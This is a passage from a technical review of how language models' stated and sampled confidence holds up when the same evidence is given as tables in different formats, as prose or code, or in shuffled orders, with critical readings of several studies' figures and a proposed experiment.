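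On WikiTableQuestions, mean stated confidence ranged from 88.9% to 99.5%, while accuracy ranged from 65.5% to 76.2%. Every model was overconfident by 23 to 30 points. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy and the highest confidence, but its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.81. Its stated confidence varied more and was usually lower for wrong answers.

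The GPT-4o result is probably based on about 500 questions. Voss gives the number as 2,000 in one place and 500 in another, with identical scores, and a breakdown of the graded answers adds up to 495.

Voss also argues that calibration is worse on tables than on text. His models had an ECE of 0.23 to 0.30 on WikiTableQuestions, which he compares with about 0.10 to 0.15 in earlier work on text. But the earlier work used different questions and models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the table. Difficulty could matter more than format. Llama 3.3 70B's ECE rose from 0.30 on WikiTableQuestions to 0.59 on TableBench, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 33%, even though both benchmarks consist of tables. A fair test would give the same model the same facts as sentences and as a table.

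### Correcting confidence with features of the table

Because stated confidence was so high, Voss tried recalibration, which adjusts the scores using questions with known answers. One standard method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that turns each confidence into a probability of being right. Voss added features of the table and the question:

P(correct | c, x) = σ(w · [c; x] + b)

Here c is the stated confidence and x contains the features, such as the numbers of rows and columns, the types of data and the words in the question that call for a calculation. The weights w and the constant b are fitted to the training questions, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The formula includes x because an answer given with 85% confidence should be more likely to be correct for a simple lookup in five rows than for a calculation over 500.

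He fitted the method to half of Llama's answers on WikiTableQuestions and tested it on the other half. Ordinary Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.315 to 0.029 but left AUROC at 0.518, because it doesn't change the order of the confidences. Its Brier score of 0.216 was no better than the 0.214 from giving every answer a confidence of 69%, the model's average accuracy. Adding the features raised AUROC to 0.619 and lowered the Brier score slightly, to 0.210. Most of the gain came from table size and question complexity.

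This correction cannot detect a problem with the format itself. The number of rows and the question are the same in CSV as in HTML, so the features don't change. If a model reads one format less accurately without lowering its stated confidence, the corrected confidence will stay too high in that format.

### Agreement across formats

Voss's main proposal, Multi-Format Agreement, uses changes of format to estimate confidence. It asks the same question with the table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, with randomness in the output turned off, and takes the most common answer. The confidence is the share of formats that gave it:

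confidence = (number of formats that gave the most common answer) / K

K is the number of formats, here four. Suppose the question is how many of the three parcels weigh more than 2 kilograms. If the model answers "2" from Markdown, HTML and JSON but "3" from CSV, the answer is "2" with confidence 3/4 = 0.75. If the model answers "2" from all four formats, the confidence is 1.

Unlike repeated sampling from CSV alone, this can expose a misreading that happens only in CSV. On WikiTableQuestions, agreement across formats had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every model:

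| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE, stated → agreement | AUROC, stated → agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 0.234 → 0.105 | 0.522 → 0.782 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 0.292 → 0.124 | 0.543 → 0.753 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.302 → 0.169 | 0.523 → 0.737 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.300 → 0.165 | 0.664 → 0.735 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.235 → 0.088 | 0.812 → 0.776 |

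The accuracy column is for the answers given with a stated confidence. Taking the most common of four answers raised accuracy by 1 to 9 points. For Gemini, agreement among the four answers was better calibrated than stated confidence but slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Voss reports that accuracy was above 85% when all four formats agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did. For Llama, however, the 66% of answers with the highest agreement were only about 80% accurate. These answers must all have been unanimous, since Llama's average agreement could not otherwise be 86.6%. The method therefore assigned 100% confidence to Llama's unanimous answers, although about one in five was wrong.

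Agreement across formats may also partly reflect how hard a question is. Voss notes that answers tend to match across formats on simpler questions, which models get right more often anyway. Agreement is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check, but it doesn't show that the model read the table correctly.

Changing the table's format often changed the model's answer. For the four pairs of formats that Voss reports, the two answers matched on only 68% to 73% of questions, averaged over the models. Accuracy could still be similar in every format if about as many answers became correct as became wrong.

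These experiments could have measured confidence lag between formats directly. Voss describes the prompt for each format as identical to the one for stated confidence, so the replies should include a confidence figure for every question in all four formats. But the main results and appendices don't give mean confidence or accuracy by format. The published results show that stated confidence was too high on tables, but not whether it fell when a new format made the answers worse.

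### Four formats or five samples

To see whether the formats themselves help, one can compare Multi-Format Agreement with repeated sampling from a single format. Voss did this with two measures based on five randomly sampled answers. One was ordinary agreement confidence. The other, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups:

confidence = 1 − H / log₂ N

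H is the entropy of the groups in bits and N is the number of answers. If three of five answers are "2" and two are "3", H is 0.97 and the confidence is 1 − 0.97 / 2.32 = 0.58, close to the ordinary agreement of 0.6. For the fifth kind of confidence, Voss asked the model in a separate step whether its answer was correct.

For Llama on WikiTableQuestions, all three measures based on several answers had an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.75, with no statistically significant differences between them. The separate check reached only 0.57. But agreement across repeated samples had a lower ECE than agreement across formats (0.096 against 0.169), and its most common answer was right more often (80.4% against 69.6%). The sampling prompt didn't include a request for a confidence figure, so the format may not explain that difference.

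On TableBench, repeated sampling was better on both scores for all three models on which Voss ran the two methods:

| Model | ECE, four formats | ECE, five samples | AUROC, four formats | AUROC, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.776 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.132 | 0.105 | 0.794 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.776 | 0.828 |

DeepSeek-V3 had an AUROC of 0.852 with four formats, but Voss ran out of credit before he could test repeated sampling. On this evidence, his claim that Multi-Format Agreement matches repeated sampling holds for Llama on WikiTableQuestions but not for TableBench.

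He also puts the cost of Multi-Format Agreement at 20% less because it needs four requests to the model instead of five, but this ignores the length of the requests. Based on token counts from Qiu and colleagues, reading a small database once in each format would take about 25,400 tokens. That is 6% less than reading it five times in Markdown (27,000 tokens), but 36% more than reading it five times in CSV (18,650 tokens).

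Agreement across repeated samples and agreement across formats seem to catch different mistakes. For Llama on WikiTableQuestions, a weighted average of the two had an AUROC of 0.807, against 0.742 for repeated sampling alone and 0.728 for agreement across formats alone. Its ECE was 0.173, no better than the 0.163 for agreement across formats alone. The combination is better for choosing which answers to check, but its confidence scores still need correcting.

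### The same mistake in every version

Agreement cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) studied a task where such errors are common. They asked 12 open models whether one thing directly causes another, using six published diagrams of cause and effect as the answer key. In a simple diagram, exposure to a virus causes an infection, and the infection causes a positive test. The right answer to "Does exposure directly cause a positive test?" is no, because exposure causes it only indirectly.

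The models answered each question under five prompts, and confidence was the share of the five answers that matched the most common one. Some prompts added definitions, solved examples or a request for reasoning, so they differed in more than format. For the larger models, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.45 for stated confidence and 0.58 for token-probability confidence. Its performance depended on the model and the diagram.

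The advantage was not statistically significant (the smallest corrected p-value was 0.1875), but the test had almost no chance of detecting an advantage with only six datasets. Even a win on all six gives a p-value of 0.031, which rises to 0.1875 after correcting for the six possible comparisons between four kinds of confidence. The result therefore leaves open whether agreement was better in general.

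Counting only the direct causes that the larger models claimed under at least four of the five prompts raised the share that matched the answer key from 25% to 33%. Kumar and colleagues point out that some of the remaining mismatches may be plausible links that the diagrams leave out. The models often recognised that two things were related but mistook an indirect effect for a direct one, and rewording the question didn't correct this.

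If a model misreads a CSV table because it loses track of the columns, its answer from the JSON version may expose the mistake. If it misinterprets "heaviest parcel" as the parcel with the highest parcel number, it can give the same wrong answer in all four formats, with 100% agreement.

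## Facts and problems written as code

Code can express rules as well as facts. Here is a delivery rule, with the facts about one parcel, in prose:

> A parcel goes by road if it weighs more than 2 kilograms and its sender has not paid for express delivery. Otherwise it goes by air. Parcel 17 weighs 2.375 kilograms. Its sender has not paid for express delivery.

And as a short Python program:

```
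parcel = 17
weight_kg = 2.375
paid_express = False

if weight_kg > 2 and not paid_express:
    route = "road"
else:
    route = "air"
```

The question "Does parcel 17 go by road or by air?" has the same answer, road, in both versions.

Some studies give a model its evidence as code. Others give it a problem in prose and have it write a program to work out the answer, which changes the method of reasoning as well as the format. Others start with code and rewrite it without changing what it does, for instance by renaming `weight_kg` to `x`.

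### Evidence given as code

In *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024) compared text and code versions of the same questions. For the code version, a model first translated the text into code, with a variable for each important fact and an `if` for each condition. It kept the original sentences as comments, which are notes that a computer ignores. The same model then read the code, without running it, and answered in ordinary language.

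The questions came from ConditionalQA and ShARC, which ask how written rules apply to a person's situation, and from BoardgameQA, which has conflicting rules and needs one to three steps of reasoning. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, a measure of accuracy that also penalises missed answers:

| Questions | GPT-3.5, text → code | Mixtral 8x7B, text → code | Mistral 7B, text → code |
|---|---|---|---|
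| ConditionalQA | 58.7 → 60.6 | 48.2 → 44.7 | 35.7 → 33.3 |
| ShARC | 63.0 → 55.0 | 53.8 → 59.1 | 43.6 → 49.9 |
| BoardgameQA, one step | 51.2 → 58.7 | 56.4 → 53.3 | 47.4 → 53.8 |
| BoardgameQA, two steps | 37.4 → 55.6 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 48.8 → 51.3 |
| BoardgameQA, three steps | 27.8 → 50.3 | 30.2 → 44.7 | 47.9 → 48.8 |

Code did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, with the largest gains on questions that needed several steps. Puerto and colleagues suggest that code helps a model keep track of facts. When they interrupted GPT-3.5 during its reasoning to ask about the facts, it made far fewer mistakes with code.

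The experiments did not measure confidence, but the format affected how readily the models committed to an answer. On ShARC and BoardgameQA, a model could reply that there was not enough information. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral gave this reply too often when the problem was in text. On BoardgameQA, Mistral instead gave it much less often with text than with code.

The code version contained the evidence twice, once as code and once as comments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format. Without the comments, GPT-3.5's score fell by 5 to 17 points. The code was also not always a faithful translation. Of the ten ConditionalQA examples the researchers checked by hand, GPT-3.5 translated eight perfectly and Mistral four.

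Part of the gain may also have depended little on the logic of the code. On the two-step questions in the development set, GPT-3.5 scored 22 points higher with code than with text. When the researchers replaced the code with irrelevant code and kept the comments, the score fell by only 9 points. But the text scores varied widely between runs, so the size of the remaining gain is uncertain.

### Reasoning in code

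Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, measured both confidence and accuracy. Their models answered the same questions in two ways, by reasoning step by step in text and by writing a Python program that a computer ran to get the answer. The researchers sampled ten answers each way and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed.

They tested four models on five sets of questions about arithmetic, dates, counting objects and repeating words. Averaged over the five sets, the results were:

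| Model | Accuracy, text → program | ECE, text → program |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 55.3% → 82.4% | 0.174 → 0.058 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.9% → 77.7% | 0.182 → 0.080 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 52.8% → 67.8% | 0.140 → 0.130 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 34.5% → 49.0% | 0.086 → 0.100 |

Programs gave a lower ECE in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, including all ten for the two OpenAI models. More than half of the total reduction for those two models came from questions about counting objects.

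Higher accuracy could explain better calibration, so Kabra and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that controlled for accuracy. Programs still lowered ECE by about 0.10 for the OpenAI models but had no significant effect for the LLaMA models. The study reports neither Brier scores nor AUROC, so it doesn't show whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better with programs.

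Calibration also depended on how much randomness was used in sampling. For LLaMA2-70B with programs, ECE on GSM8K Hard (arithmetic problems with large numbers) was 0.03 at the standard setting and 0.38 with very little randomness, where the samples mostly agreed even though only 46% of the answers were right. At a setting in between, programs were better calibrated than text on all five sets. Comparisons of agreement confidence between formats should therefore use more than one setting.

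Running the program may explain much of the advantage. A model that reasons in text can make a different arithmetic slip in each sample, which lowers agreement between samples, while a computer does the same calculation identically every time. Kabra and colleagues did not test having the model work through its own program without a computer.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) added that condition in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, but they measured only accuracy. Six models tried 1,113 problems, such as sorting, long arithmetic and finding paths through networks. Accuracy was 17.2% when they reasoned in text, 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked through it themselves, and 48.8% when a computer ran the same program. The gain came from running the code, and writing the reasoning as code made no measurable difference. Running the code may also explain why programs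 improve calibration, but nobody has tested this in the same way.

### Code rewritten without changing what it does

A program behaves the same if someone renames its variables or replaces a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop. Researchers can confirm this by running both versions, so they can use rewritten code to make pairs of items that they know have the same right answer.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked 14 models to predict the output of small Python functions from a benchmark called CRUXEval. They restructured the functions in one version and gave the variables common but irrelevant names in another. Most of the open models lost only a few points. Among the proprietary models, the differences were larger:

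| Model | Original | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

The drop for GPT-5.2 may not be specific to rewritten functions. In another test, Spiess and colleagues changed only the prompt, telling the model to watch for data types and errors. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 76.2%, about the same as with the rewritten functions. Its 99% may therefore depend on the exact text of a published benchmark, perhaps because it had memorised some of the answers.

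In *When Names Disappear* (2025), DeepSeek V3's accuracy at predicting program outputs fell from 90.0% to 69.3% when the names in the code became ambiguous. The paper argues that familiar names can act as cues for memorised outputs. If so, a confidence level checked on published programs may be too high for a company's own code, even if that code is no harder.

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tested whether models could work out what kinds of data a function takes and returns. Rewriting the names cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 to 64% of its original level. None of these three studies reports whether confidence also fell.

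*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) recorded both confidence and accuracy on rewritten code. The study used five versions of each program: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with its steps scattered so that the order is hard to follow, and one with both meaningless names and scattered steps. The two strongest models did worse with misleading names than with meaningless ones. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 63.8% on the original programs, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones.

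To study confidence, they gave nine models 50 other programs in all five versions. They measured token-probability confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the whole reply. Compared with meaningless names, misleading names lowered confidence in wrong answers on 26 programs and raised it on 24. The direction depended partly on the model, as confidence in wrong answers mostly fell for models specialised in code and more often rose for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

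Misleading names also weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. When the new names were slightly misleading, accuracy rose gradually across the middle of the confidence range. When they were very misleading, accuracy peaked at about 55% at fairly low confidence, then dropped to about 33% as confidence increased. At the highest confidence, accuracy collapsed in both groups. Le and colleagues think some models had got stuck repeating themselves, which makes each token easy to predict and so gives a useless answer high confidence.

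They also report that confident errors were twice as common when very misleading names coincided with unusual uncertainty about the names (8 of 80 answers, or 10%, against 10 of 202, or 5%, in a comparison group). These counts are too small to be sure of a difference.

The study can't show whether confidence fell as far as accuracy, because Le and colleagues rescaled confidence within each combination of model and condition. The rescaled values show whether confidence in an answer was higher or lower than usual for that combination. They are not probabilities, so calculating the confidence lag would require the original probabilities or a separate question about confidence.

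There is even less evidence on rare programming languages. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured how well models predict the next token in code from 881 GitHub projects. The models' predictions were consistently less certain for Shell, a language for computer commands, than for Java. Without a matching measure of accuracy, this difference in confidence could reflect either good or bad calibration.

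### Stated confidence about code

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Open the Oyster*, measured the confidence that models state when they reason about code, but did not change the format. They tested six models on two benchmarks. In CRUXEval, a model predicts a function's output from its input, or a possible input from its output. REval has 3,152 questions about what happens while a program runs, such as whether a given line will execute.

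The models gave a confidence percentage with each answer. Wang and colleagues then tried two ways of asking for it again. In one, they told the model to imagine that its answer was wrong and reconsider its confidence. In the other, they had a fresh copy of the model rate the answer. They also applied Platt scaling, the correction that Voss used for tables.

Their results need some care because their ECE is not the usual one. It is the average distance between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 or 0), without grouping the answers. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has a usual ECE of zero, but under their definition it would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Good corrections can make this score worse. For DeepSeek-V3 on CRUXEval outputs, Platt scaling raised it from 0.337 to 0.418 while improving the Brier score.

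The Brier scores for predicting CRUXEval outputs are more informative:

| Model | First stated confidence | After imagining the answer was wrong | First confidence after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.257 | 0.194 | 0.202 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.420 | 0.271 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.317 | 0.260 | 0.222 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.477 | 0.352 | 0.246 |

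For five of the six models, the first stated confidence had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would give. DeepSeek-R1 did far better, but largely because it was rarely wrong. Its corrected scores imply an accuracy of about 98%, and stating 98% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.02.

Asking the model to reconsider helped on this task but could hurt on others. Reconsidering its predictions of which lines of a program would run worsened Qwen3-14B's Brier score from 0.048 to 0.285. Its first answers were usually right, so the added doubt made its confidence too low.

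Platt scaling brought average confidence close to accuracy, but the corrected confidence was still a poor guide to whether an individual answer was correct. On CRUXEval outputs, the corrected Brier scores were only 1% to 11% better than those from giving every answer the same average confidence. Wang and colleagues also warn that the correction narrows the range of confidence values, which makes it harder for developers to decide what to check.

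Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, found a similar limit in seven models trained to detect defects and security flaws in code. Platt scaling and two other corrections often improved calibration scores but did not consistently help in choosing which answers to accept.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured confidence on the same evidence in prose and in code. Puerto and colleagues had paired items but no measure of confidence, while Wang and colleagues measured confidence but had no paired items. An experiment that combined the two could work as follows:

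1. A program generates random rules and facts, such as the delivery rule with new weights and conditions, and writes each set out in prose and in code. The code has no comments, so each version contains the evidence only once. Because the items are new, a model cannot have memorised the answers.
2. Each model answers the same question about both versions and states its confidence, with the same instructions each time and no way to run the code. The researchers also record token probabilities and repeat each question to measure agreement.
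3. For each kind of confidence, the researchers compare over-confidence, Brier score and AUROC between the two formats, and calculate the confidence lag.
4. If accuracy is lower in code, they add conditions to the prose questions until accuracy falls by the same amount, to check whether difficulty alone explains the lag.

Changing only the names in the code could separate their effect from that of programming syntax. In the delivery rule, for example, `paid_express` could become `x` or the misleading `paid_standard`. The program would still send parcel 17 by road, so any change in a model's accuracy or confidence would come from the name.

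## The order in which evidence is given

Reordering the rows in a table of parcels doesn't change the facts it contains. The same is true of search results and, usually, of the options in a multiple-choice question. Order is a convenient format change to study because a program can put the same evidence in many orders without changing a word.

### When order should not matter

Statisticians call observations exchangeable if every order of them has the same probability. For three observations, p(z₁, z₂, z₃) = p(z₃, z₁, z₂), and likewise for the other orders. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a trial of a headache medicine. If 30 of the first 50 patients recover, the chance that the next one recovers depends on that count, not on whether the recoveries came early or late.

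A language model reads the patients as a sequence. Nearly all current models mark each token with its position, and these marks can affect the prediction. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, trained small models on random sequences of 0s and 1s to isolate this effect. Without position marks, a model made the same prediction for every order, apart from rounding error. When a model used any of four common kinds of position marks, its predictions varied slightly with the order.

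These small models were built so that order had no effect unless they had position marks. In an ordinary language model, each token can be influenced only by the tokens before it, so order could matter even without the marks. Models also learn position biases, such as GPT-3's tendency to favour answers near the end of the prompt.

### When order carries meaning

Suppose a delivery log has two lines, "Parcel 17 loaded onto van" and "Parcel 17 taken off van", with no timestamps. Only their order indicates whether the parcel is still on the van. Shuffling the lines removes that information, so a model should become less confident about where the parcel is.

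Chlon and colleagues removed information about the order of examples by changing the position marks in Qwen2.5-7B so that every example in the prompt appeared to start at the same place. They scored the predictions by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, where lower is better. When the examples were exchangeable, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, and log loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. Log loss rose from 0.124 to 0.660 when the task depended on which example came first.

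Order can also have little effect. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports an experiment in which models extracted answers from written reasoning with its lines shuffled. Shuffling the lines did not change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The experiment did not measure confidence.

### A test with invented patients

Falck and colleagues tested whether language models have the martingale property, which means that a model's prediction does not change, on average, after it adds its own invented observations to the data. Every model that treats data as exchangeable must have this property.

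Suppose a model has seen 50 patients and gives the next one a 60% chance of recovery. It then invents a patient, adds that patient to the list and predicts again. If the invented patient recovered, the new prediction might be 62%, and if not, 57%. The model invents a recovery 60% of the time, so its average prediction is still 60%:

0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.60

If the prediction rose to 67% after an invented recovery, the average would be 63%. The model would have become more optimistic without any new evidence. In general, the property requires that

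p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

for every k. The next patient and the k-th patient from now must have the same chance of recovery, given what the model has seen so far. A model that fails this test does not treat the data as exchangeable, but one that passes may still be sensitive to order in other ways.

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They compared each with a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior belief and updates it by the rules of probability. After seeing 50 random 0s and 1s, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more values, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more common when the models generated 100 values instead of 25.

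In the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data were short descriptions of patients. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from data in a prompt in a Bayesian way.

Failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The researchers mainly used short sequences for this reason. Their data was simple and artificial, and all the models they tested are now old.

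They also measured how uncertain each model was about the underlying rate, using the spread of its estimates across many generated sequences. With few observations, GPT-3.5's spread was narrower than a Bayesian model's. They call this over-confidence, but they did not compare the spread with the accuracy of GPT-3.5's answers.

### The cost of an arbitrary order

Chlon and colleagues accept that models violate exchangeability. They argue that the useful question is how much the violations cost, measured in log loss.

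Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 when the evidence is in one order and 0.5 when it is in another. The cost of having to pick an order arbitrarily can be worked out in three steps:

1. The log losses for the two orders are −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and −ln 0.5 = 0.693, with a mean of 0.399.
2. The average of the two probabilities is 0.7, which has a log loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357.
3. The difference, 0.043 before rounding the two losses, is the expected cost of using one arbitrary order instead of the average. The unit is the nat, used for log loss with natural logarithms.

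Chlon and colleagues prove a general version, which compares the model with an ideal Bayesian prediction b:

mean of KL(b ‖ q) over orders = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

Here q is the model's prediction for one order and q̄ is its average over all the orders. KL(b ‖ q) is the average extra log loss from using q when b is the right distribution. J is the order-averaging gain, 0.043 in the example. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives the same probabilities in every order to the outcomes that have nonzero probability under b. A positive gain therefore shows only that the model's predictions differ between some orders, and the size of the gain shows whether the difference matters.

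The excess loss was small when the researchers had models predict random symbols. After 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits above the ideal with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits above it with four. The researchers had mixed 1% uniform guessing into the predictions to avoid probabilities near zero.

This result is compatible with that of Falck and colleagues. A model can have low log loss on real observations and still drift when it continues from its own output. A drug company that asked a model to invent the remaining 50 patients would still face this drift, because each small error would feed into the next prediction.

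Log loss, like the Brier score, can improve just because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better, so it is not a direct measure of calibration.

### Shuffled passages

Chlon and colleagues tested realistic evidence using 3,059 items, each with 3 to 60 passages of text. The order-averaging gain was 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. A gain of 0.10 would result from a probability of about 0.9 under one order and 0.36 under another, and a gain of 0.01 from probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6.

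Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, describe the same test in more detail but call the first model Qwen2-7B. Each item had two possible answers, and the models judged it with the passages in 16 different orders. The researchers divided the passages into six bands and shuffled only within each band, so a passage from the beginning could not move to the end.

They took the answer the model preferred in the original order, whether or not it was correct, and measured how its probability varied across the other orders. The 0.104-nat gain therefore shows how much the order affected the model's support for that answer. It doesn't show how much averaging improved the model's predictions of the correct answer, or whether the model's confidence was calibrated.

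The probabilities varied more when there were more passages. In a supplementary test, the variation grew much more slowly for Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 than for the two small models. However, the figure for Qwen2-7B looks wrong. If the formula uses natural logarithms, as the paper's theory does, the average distance from the mean probability would rise by 113 points between 3 and 60 passages, but it cannot exceed 50 points.

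Larger models may also look steadier because they are more certain. A change of 1 in the log-odds moves a probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 99% to 99.6%. The researchers also measured changes in log-odds for two of the larger models, and order still had a clear effect.

Where the evidence appears in the prompt can also matter. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* found that probabilities were largely stable under ordinary paraphrases, but its two stability rates fell to 70.8% and 81.3% when the evidence came before the definitions of the possible conclusions.

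### Wrong in every order

Chlon and colleagues also shuffled the solved examples in a prompt. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with eight examples in 16 orders. Averaging the model's probabilities over the orders barely changed accuracy (69.9% to 70.1%) or log loss (0.7235 to 0.7212).

The averaged answer was wrong on 359 questions. On 319 of them, the model was wrong whichever order the evidence came in.

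On multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they also measured calibration. Averaging over eight orders of the examples lowered expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.320 to 0.310, while accuracy stayed near 43%.

Chlon, Karim and Awada warn that a set of answers can be "stably wrong" when the evidence is inadequate. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 under every order, averaging over orders gains nothing, and the log loss is still 2.303. Agreement across orders, like agreement across table formats, therefore doesn't show that the answers are right.

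They propose a rule for when a model should decline to answer. The rule divides the average log loss over the orders by a threshold based on the lowest probability in any order, and the model answers if the result is at least 1. They report that, in a test on 528 items, a version of Gemma-2-9B declined to answer 24% of the items and at most 0.7% of its answers were hallucinations.

The rule needs a reference answer to calculate the loss. The researchers used the known correct answers in this test, but in practice a database or another checking program would have to supply one. The formula also seems to fail in the case they warn about. When every order gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 and the target reliability is 95%, the threshold is 1.994. The ratio is 2.303 / 1.994 = 1.15, so the model would answer.

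### Shuffled answer options

Experiments that reorder answer options have measured confidence and accuracy together. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested two small models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, showing the four options for each question in eight orders. The smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, changed its answer in at least one order on 77% of the questions, and Qwen3-1.7B did so on 55%.

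The researchers then averaged the probabilities over four orders, arranged so that each option appeared once under each letter. A preference for the letter A, for example, then helps every option equally. The table compares the average result for a single order with the result for four orders combined:

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.6% → 57.9% | 49.4% → 54.7% | 0.182 → 0.032 | 0.687 → 0.721 |
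| Qwen3-1.7B | 91.4% → 79.7% | 67.4% → 71.3% | 0.240 → 0.084 | 0.777 → 0.796 |

Over-confidence fell from 18 points to 3 for the smaller model and from 24 to 8 for the larger one. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence, and the rest from higher accuracy. Confidence falls because the model's probabilities change with the order. If a model gives one option 90% in two orders and 4% in the other two, its average for that option is 47%.

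A model's confidence when it sees the evidence in one order may help predict whether its answer would change in another. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) tested Laya, a small model that chooses between options but does not generate text. Its answer changed with the order on 54% of the questions in the least confident third and 8% in the most confident third. Language models judged which answers were correct, so the study's accuracy figures are less reliable than its figures for changed answers.

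The researchers also tried to make Laya less sensitive to order. Its answers changed with the order of the options on 26% of questions. Further training with shuffled options reduced this share to 7%, while the same training without shuffling reduced it to 11%. When the options had the same position marks and the model processed them separately, the share fell to 0.5%.

Stated confidence gave much less warning in a larger model. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked Qwen3-14B 1,502 MMLU questions with the options in four orders, five times each. They grouped the questions by the model's most common answer in each order. They also trained a version of the model to state better confidence:

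| Most common answer | Original: confidence | Original: accuracy | Trained: confidence | Trained: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all four orders | 93.8% | 98.7% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| Changed with the order | 84.8% | 42.0% | 62.2% | 45.0% |
| The same wrong answer in all four orders | 88.9% | 4.4% | 69.4% | 6.0% |

When the original model's answer depended on the order, its accuracy was 57 points lower than in the first group, but its confidence was only 9 points lower. Someone who saw just one order would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

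Xi and colleagues used a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. They replaced the confidence figures in the model's replies with these estimates and trained a base version of the model on the edited replies. ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.729 to 0.854.

Changing the order of the options affected the trained model's confidence more than the original's, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 1.8 points respectively. The original was steadier because its confidence was about 90% for almost every answer. It would have looked like the better model if the two had been compared only on invariance.

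The training helped least with mistakes that the model made whatever order the evidence came in. Its confidence in those answers was still 69%, though only 6% of them were right. The classifier was also overconfident about the original model's consistent mistakes, giving them an average of 67%, so the training gave the model no reliable signal to doubt them.

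## Foreign numerals, number formats, units and dates

The string 4.359 means a little over four in the United States and more than four thousand in Germany. The date 03/04/2025 is 4 March if the month comes first and 3 April if the day does. Changing the number or date convention can preserve all the information, as changing a table's format does, or it can make the evidence ambiguous.

### Two strings with two readings

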